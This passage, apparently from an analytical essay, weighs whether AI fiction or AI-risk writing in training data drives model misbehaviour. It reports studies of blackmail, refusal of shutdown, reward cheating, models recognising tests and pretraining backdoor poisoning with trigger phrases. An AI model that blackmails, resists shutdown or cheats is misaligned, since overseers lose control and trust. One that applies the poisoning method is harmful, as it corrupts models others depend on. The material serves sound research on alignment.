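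The estimates in the first two rows are hard to reconcile for English-only pages. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's, although both teams used the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages, extracted the text differently and corrected for AI text that the detector missed. They also seem to have used a looser threshold, since the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% in Pew's study. Their second detector was hardly better than chance on web pages, so the correction depends heavily on how well the first detector performs on test texts. The rise is well established, but the level for English pages could be anywhere between the two estimates.

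AI-written text is more common on some kinds of site than others. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and they cite an audit that found AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles in summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 40% for contributions to the publishing sites Medium and Quora. None of these studies reports separate figures for text about AI, but if that text follows the same pattern, product pages, company blogs and amateur commentary have gained much more AI-written material than university pages or established newspapers.

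AI-written articles also don't fit neatly into the category of sincere risk analysis. Suppose a marketer who wants to attract visitors asks a chatbot for 800 words on why AI might escape human control, then posts the result without reading it. The marketer has presented the article as true and can fairly be blamed if it is wrong, but may not believe its claims, and Searle requires anyone who asserts something to believe it.

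The most workable rule is to label stance by how the publisher presents the text, just as the label for a role-play log depends on the person who set it up. The marketer's article then counts as asserted, though its sincerity is doubtful. Researchers should mark probable machine authorship separately and report risk analysis with and without the marked texts. They should use those marks only for totals, because detectors are unreliable on single texts. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter is unresolved.

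### Growth in tokens and growth in share

The growth factor for the amount of one kind of text in a collection is the growth factor of its share multiplied by that of the whole collection. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of companies' annual reports that mentioned AI risk rose about 15-fold, from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The number of such reports rose more, 23-fold, from 28 to 643, because the collection itself grew from about 1,000 reports to 1,561.

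The amount of fiction about AI could easily rise while its share of all text about AI falls, or the reverse. The figures below are invented and compare two snapshots of the same total size.

| Kind of AI text | 2022 (million tokens) | 2026 (million tokens) | Growth | Share in 2022 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 100 | 200 | 2-fold | 20% | 5% |
| Sincere risk analysis | 50 | 400 | 8-fold | 10% | 10% |
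| Other news | 150 | 1,000 | 6.7-fold | 30% | 25% |
| Product and company text | 100 | 1,600 | 16-fold | 20% | 40% |
| Everything else | 100 | 800 | 8-fold | 20% | 20% |
| **Total** | **500** | **4,000** | **8-fold** | **100%** | **100%** |

Fiction doubles, but its share of AI text falls by three quarters because news and product text grow much faster. Its share of all text doubles, since the snapshots are the same size. Risk analysis grows eightfold, but its share of AI text stays the same. Someone could therefore quote a correct figure from the same table to argue either that fiction is fading from the data or that it is becoming more common.

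The ranking also reverses, from twice as much fiction as risk analysis in 2022 to half as much in 2026. With steady growth rates, the two would be equal in 2024. A critic who blames science fiction and one who blames safety writing could therefore each be right about which kind is larger, if the first measured an old corpus and the second a new one. The web pages that Tice and colleagues filtered date from before 2023, so even a perfect breakdown of them would be weak evidence of the balance in 2026 training data.

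Excluding machine-written text could reverse the ranking again. If AI wrote 60% of the risk analysis in the 2026 snapshot and 10% of the fiction, people wrote 160 million tokens of risk analysis and 180 million of fiction. A model trained on the full snapshot would still process twice as much risk analysis as fiction.

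## What a share can say about which kind shaped a model

A model that reads twice as much risk analysis as fiction hasn't necessarily learned more from it. People who claim that fiction "dominates" could mean that it supplies the most tokens about AI, that a typical token of it changes a model the most, or that the genre as a whole has the largest effect. A corpus study measures only the number of tokens. The claim that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people concerns the effect of the whole genre:

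total influence = tokens read × average influence per token

Influence is how much a piece of training text changes a particular behaviour of the trained model. For example, a story about a robot that fakes obedience might make a model more deceptive without making it resist shutdown.

Suppose a model trains on k times as many tokens of fiction as of risk analysis. Risk analysis then has the greater total influence only if its influence per token is more than k times that of fiction. The table applies this rule to the rough estimates from counts of stories, news, papers and forum posts. For the large book collection, it uses the invented example of a model that trains on 5 million books four times.

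| Case | Fiction | Risk analysis | k, the break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates, all kinds of harm | 288 million tokens | 454 million | 0.63 |
| Only AIs that escape control | 144 million | 99 million | 1.5 |
| High estimate for fiction | 2.3 billion | 454 million | 5.1 |
| Large book collection | 8.9 billion | 454 million | 20 |

With the middle estimates, risk analysis would shape a model more than fiction would, even if its tokens had only 70% of the influence of fiction's. With the large book collection, its tokens would need more than 20 times the influence to do so. A difference that large is conceivable. If 80% of an essay on deceptive AI discusses how AIs behave, compared with 4% of a novel with an AI character, the essay has 20 times as much relevant material per token. Counting only passages about AI removes much of that difference, but those passages can still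 differ in how directly they describe behaviour.

### Where multiplication fails

The break-even rule assumes that every token of a kind has the same effect, which is unlikely when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. In an earlier invented example, four passes over the books put fiction ahead of risk analysis, by 140 million tokens to 120 million. If each pass instead has half the effect of the one before, four passes count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 passes. Fiction then comes to 60 + (20 × 1.875) = 97.5 million effective tokens and risk analysis to 100 + (5 × 1.875) = 109.4 million, so risk analysis is ahead again.

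Additional text of either kind can also have less effect the more of it there already is. Suppose the total influence of T million tokens of either kind is proportional to T / (T + 50). With 400 million tokens of fiction and 50 million of risk analysis, k is 8, but the totals are 0.89 and 0.50, so fiction has less than twice the influence. A company that removed a tenth of the fiction would reduce fiction's influence by only about 1%.

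Some text has negative influence, meaning it makes a behaviour less likely. If half of all AI stories make a model slightly worse and half make it slightly better, the genre's total influence could be close to zero however many tokens it has. *Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a related effect in fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of a dataset could make models much worse than training on all of it. For a dataset of insecure code, this raised the models' "evil" scores from about 1% to about 10%. The rest of the data had apparently diluted or counteracted the harmful part.

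### What 250 documents can do

The rule is least reliable for small sets of text with a very specific pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text.

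At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect changed little across this roughly 22-fold drop in share, so in these experiments the outcome was predicted by the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

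This weakens the argument that a small body of writing is harmless because it makes up a tiny share of the corpus. Ten or eleven essays of 40,000 tokens each would contain about as much text as the 250 planted documents. But nothing else in the corpus taught the models what should follow the trigger, whereas a great deal of conflicting text could shape a model's attitude to being shut down. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior. Their results show that a small share doesn't rule out a large effect, but they don't show that ten essays about scheming AIs would have one.

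The released research transcripts that reportedly gave Claude 4 a deceptive persona may be a natural example of a small, specific set of text having a large effect. Transformer also describes tests by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4 inferred that it was being tested less than 10% of the time. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, explicitly mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, probably because its training had exposed it to misalignment tests. Such tests are safety research, not fiction, and must make up a tiny part of all training data.

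### Models trained with and without AI text

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that text about AI affects models' behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. They trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI. They trained two more on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

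The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from the textbook, so no documents matched them.

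| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| 1% misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| 1% alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The figures after post-training are for models whose instructions told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

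The benefit of the alignment text is large, extends to the held-out questions and persists after post-training. The evidence of harm from the misalignment text is weaker. The model trained with that text did 6 points worse than the unfiltered one on the main questions and no worse on the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 6-point gap could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

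Random guessing would also produce 50% misaligned choices, which is close to both 45% and 51%. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, which may explain part of the 14-point gap between it and the filtered model.

After post-training, the model with added misalignment text did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, the same documents make a model worse at one stage and better at a later one, so anyone reporting a figure for their influence has to say at which stage they measured it.

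Timing made an even bigger difference. In the main experiment, the researchers spread 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment text through pretraining and midtraining. In another version, they added only 500 million tokens, in a short final stage before post-training. Misaligned choices rose to 73.5% on the main questions and 68% on the held-out ones, well above chance. After post-training, this model still made misaligned choices 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

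The late documents raised misaligned choices by 29 points, or 58 points per billion tokens. The documents that were spread throughout training raised them by 6 points, or 1.1 points per billion. The same kind of text therefore had about 50 times as much influence per token when it came last. That factor is larger than any break-even ratio in the table above, so even if we reliably counted 20 times as much fiction as risk analysis, we couldn't tell which had more influence.

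### Why the 14 points can't be divided

The filter removed fiction, risk analysis, news and everything else about AI, along with many pages that weren't about AI. The researchers replaced everything it removed with repeats of other pages. The 14-point fall is an estimate of the combined effect of these changes, and many different splits between fiction and risk analysis would produce the same result. The percentages below are rates of misaligned choices in five hypothetical cases.

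| What caused the 14 points | Nothing removed | Only fiction removed | Only risk analysis removed | All AI text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fiction | 45% | 32% | 44% | 31% |
| Mostly risk analysis | 45% | 44% | 32% | 31% |
| Fiction and risk analysis together, neither enough alone | 45% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Fiction or risk analysis, either enough alone | 45% | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| News and other AI text | 45% | 45% | 45% | 31% |

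Tice and colleagues measured only the two outer columns, which are identical in every row. If either kind of text alone is enough to produce the behaviour, the question of which one caused it has no good answer, because removing only one of them would not have changed how the model behaved.

The results from the added documents don't separate the effect of fiction from that of risk analysis either. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film summaries, and the researchers report results only for the mixture.

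Tice and colleagues came closer to comparing kinds of text in a smaller experiment. Using models trained on filtered data, they tested two sets of stories about good AIs. One contained 881 million tokens of rewritten public-domain fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The other contained 28,872 shorter stories, totalling 346 million tokens. Both sets reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did.

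The researchers suggest that many of the tokens in stories go to plot, scenery and other characters. This fits the idea that fiction has less influence per token, but the comparison isn't a fair test of genre because the targeted documents described the same kinds of high-stakes choices as the questions, while most of the stories were about something else. The questions also came from safety writing, so they may favour text that discusses the risks safety writers worry about, and questions based on the plots of robot films might have given a different result.

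### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, or about 340 million tokens. A second was trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third received neither set. All three were then post-trained on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

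On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though all of them did well and the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The gaps were smaller still on the held-out questions. The two versions with extra documents scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests, which covered behaviors including deception and removing safety checks. In the agent tests, the three versions didn't differ significantly on average.

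Blackmail was one of the two exceptions among the chat tests. The version trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, as the self-fulfilling hypothesis predicts. But both behaved substantially better than the version trained on neither. Documents about misaligned AIs apparently made blackmail less likely, perhaps because, as OpenAI suggests, any text on the subject made alignment more prominent to the model. The version trained on documents about bad AIs did best on the other exception, a test of concern for human well-being.

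These results are evidence against a simple rule that text about bad AIs produces bad AIs, but they don't show that pretraining text has no effect on a model's character. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that documents from earlier in training might have more lasting effects, and that some versions may have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. The company also tested only one set of invented scenarios, so we can't tell from the results how a model would respond to novels or real research papers.

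The fading effect is broadly what the AI Futures Project expected. The group cites an earlier Anthropic experiment that trained models on fake encyclopaedia articles and blog posts. A model cheated more after training on documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats to earn rewards than after training on documents claiming it never does. Post-training that addressed behaviour then removed nearly all of the difference. The experiment also shows that plain statements can change behaviour without a story, at least temporarily.

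The AI Futures Project also argues that post-training will matter more as it takes up more of the computing power, and cites a projection that reasoning training would reach half of the total by 2026. It concedes that it knows of no formal argument that a stage's share of computing power equals its share of a model's values. An argument based on the number of tokens has the same weakness. In the smaller models, alignment text still had a benefit after identical post-training (9% against 34%), which is evidence that early text can matter even when later training follows.

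### A cure made of stories

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which AIs follow the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The model then misbehaved significantly less in tests that tempted it to, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

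The second result doesn't isolate the effect of fiction because the set was mixed. In a separate comparison that is more informative about stories, the researchers added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) showing characters with good psychological skills to their other documents, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They are unsure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

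The success of good stories doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem. In the same research, 3 million tokens in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, but this doesn't imply that bad advice to users caused the blackmail. In the models from Tice and colleagues, removing nearly all AI text lowered misaligned choices by 14 points, while adding good documents to the unfiltered data lowered them by 36. The added documents did more than undo the measured effect of existing AI text, so they must also have taught the model something new or offset other influences.

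The stories show that fiction can influence behaviour. Their 14 million tokens are only about 5% of the middle estimate for AI fiction in an open web corpus, but they were added after pretraining, so they probably had far more influence per token than novels scattered through the web.

### Tracing a reply back to its sources

Influence functions are a more direct way to find out which text shaped a model. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given passage.

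Researchers start with a prompt and a reply. They calculate how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply, then how training on the passage would change the parameters. The passage has a high influence if it would move them in a direction that makes the reply more likely. In symbols,

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the logarithm of the reply's probability, and L is the model's prediction penalty on passage z. ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter. H measures how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the parameters change, so it limits changes that would worsen predictions on other passages.

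For a model with one parameter, suppose f changes at a rate of 2, L changes at a rate of −3, and H is 100. The influence is −2 × (1/100) × (−3) = 0.06. One more copy of the passage would multiply the reply's probability by e^0.06, an increase of about 6%.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied an approximation of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a reply from an early Anthropic assistant, which had been asked to consent to being shut down and refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a sequel to *2001* in which the crew is about to leave and HAL asks why they can't stay.

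Grosse and colleagues summarise the top passages for this reply as largely science fiction about humanlike AIs, often with a desire for self-preservation. The ten passages they list are more varied:

- Three are fiction or role-play about machines: the HAL scene, a household AI that won't unlock the door, and a comment thread in which people question a machine species.
- Three are fiction without an AI in the passage: a man dying of thirst meets a snake, geometric shapes discuss a one-dimensional world, and an alien considers whether to let humans continue existing.
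- One is a list of stock replies for a chatbot, many of which deny that it has feelings.
- Three are on unrelated subjects: American policy on terrorism, a truck sale that went wrong, and the right to refuse an organ donation or a pregnancy.

None of the ten is sincere analysis of AI risk, which supports the science-fiction claim for this one reply. But a filter that removes text about evil AIs would leave in most of the ten, and might even leave in the HAL scene, since HAL harms nobody in it.

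Two other replies had different sources. Asked to plan paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would, the assistant included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. Asked about its goals, it replied that it wanted power and resources. According to Grosse and colleagues, the most influential passages for both replies were almost entirely articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch. Its influence on the reply about goals was 0.088, which means that one more copy in the training data would have made that reply about 9% more probable.

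The passages linked to the paperclip plan again seem more mixed than the summary suggests. The four most influential are a review of a computer game about paperclips, a paper arguing that we may live in a simulation, an interview about abolishing suffering, and a text on machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves. Only the last is clearly about AI risk. Even so, the study linked one of the same model's troubling replies mainly to fiction and two others mainly to non-fiction, so which kind dominates may differ from one behaviour to the next.

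### Why a list of top passages isn't a total

In a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages supplied only 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. Grosse and colleagues don't divide the remaining influence by kind of text.

Suppose ten stories each have an influence of 0.1, while a million passages of risk analysis average 0.00001. The ten most influential passages would all be fiction, with a combined influence of 1, but the risk analysis would have a combined influence of 10. To compare whole genres, researchers would need the average influence of randomly sampled passages of each kind, including those whose influence is zero or negative.

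Grosse and colleagues also note several limits of their method. It estimates small changes around the finished model and can miss larger changes during training. They searched only part of the training data and analyzed only some of each model's layers. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculations used models that had only been pretrained. The results also depended heavily on model size. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages for the shutdown reply included a history of American bishops, which merely shared words such as "existing" with the reply.

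No attribution study from 2025 or 2026 appears to trace AI self-preservation to kinds of pretraining text. The nearest work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, behaves badly in many other situations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits and cause the misbehaviour. Suppressing these patterns could lower the misbehaviour to about 1%. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the patterns. The top documents included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful behaviour.

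This fits the suggestion that a model might learn blackmail from stories in which people blackmail each other. If so, part of the cause could lie outside text about AI, and comparing AI fiction with AI risk analysis would not reveal it. But the evidence is indirect. A document about a villain may activate a villain pattern without having helped to create it, and the researchers used an open corpus because the models' real training data wasn't public.

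*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence estimates to select training examples that made models more or less misaligned, but the most influential examples weren't the same for every model. More wrong and more assertive advice tended to have more influence, yet selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than using the influence estimates. The researchers couldn't explain what made certain examples so harmful. If influence varies this much within a narrow set of bad advice, a single figure for the influence per token of "fiction" would hide a lot of variation, and one model's figure might not apply to another.

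### What each claim needs

| Claim | Quantity it needs | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| Most writing about AI is fiction | Fiction's share of tokens about AI | Rough estimates, which make a majority unlikely |
| Safety writing is an unusually concentrated source of misaligned AIs | The part of each kind's tokens that depicts misaligned AI | No published figure |
| Text about AI makes models less aligned | Behaviour of otherwise identical models with and without it | 45% against 31% misaligned choices in small models (Tice and colleagues) |
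| Science fiction taught models to misbehave | Fiction's total influence on that behaviour, compared with other kinds | Top passages for one shutdown reply, but no totals (Grosse and colleagues) |
| Safety writing taught models to misbehave | Its total influence on that behaviour, compared with other kinds | Top passages for two replies about power and resources, but no totals (Grosse and colleagues) |
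| Good stories make models behave better | Behaviour with and without the added stories | Lower rates of misbehaviour in Claude models (Kutasov and colleagues) |
| A small body of text can't matter | Effect of a fixed number of documents as the corpus grows | 250 documents were enough for one narrow behaviour (Souly and colleagues) |
| Post-training outweighs what a model read earlier | Differences that remain after full post-training | A large gap in small models; little consistent difference in a stronger one (OpenAI) |
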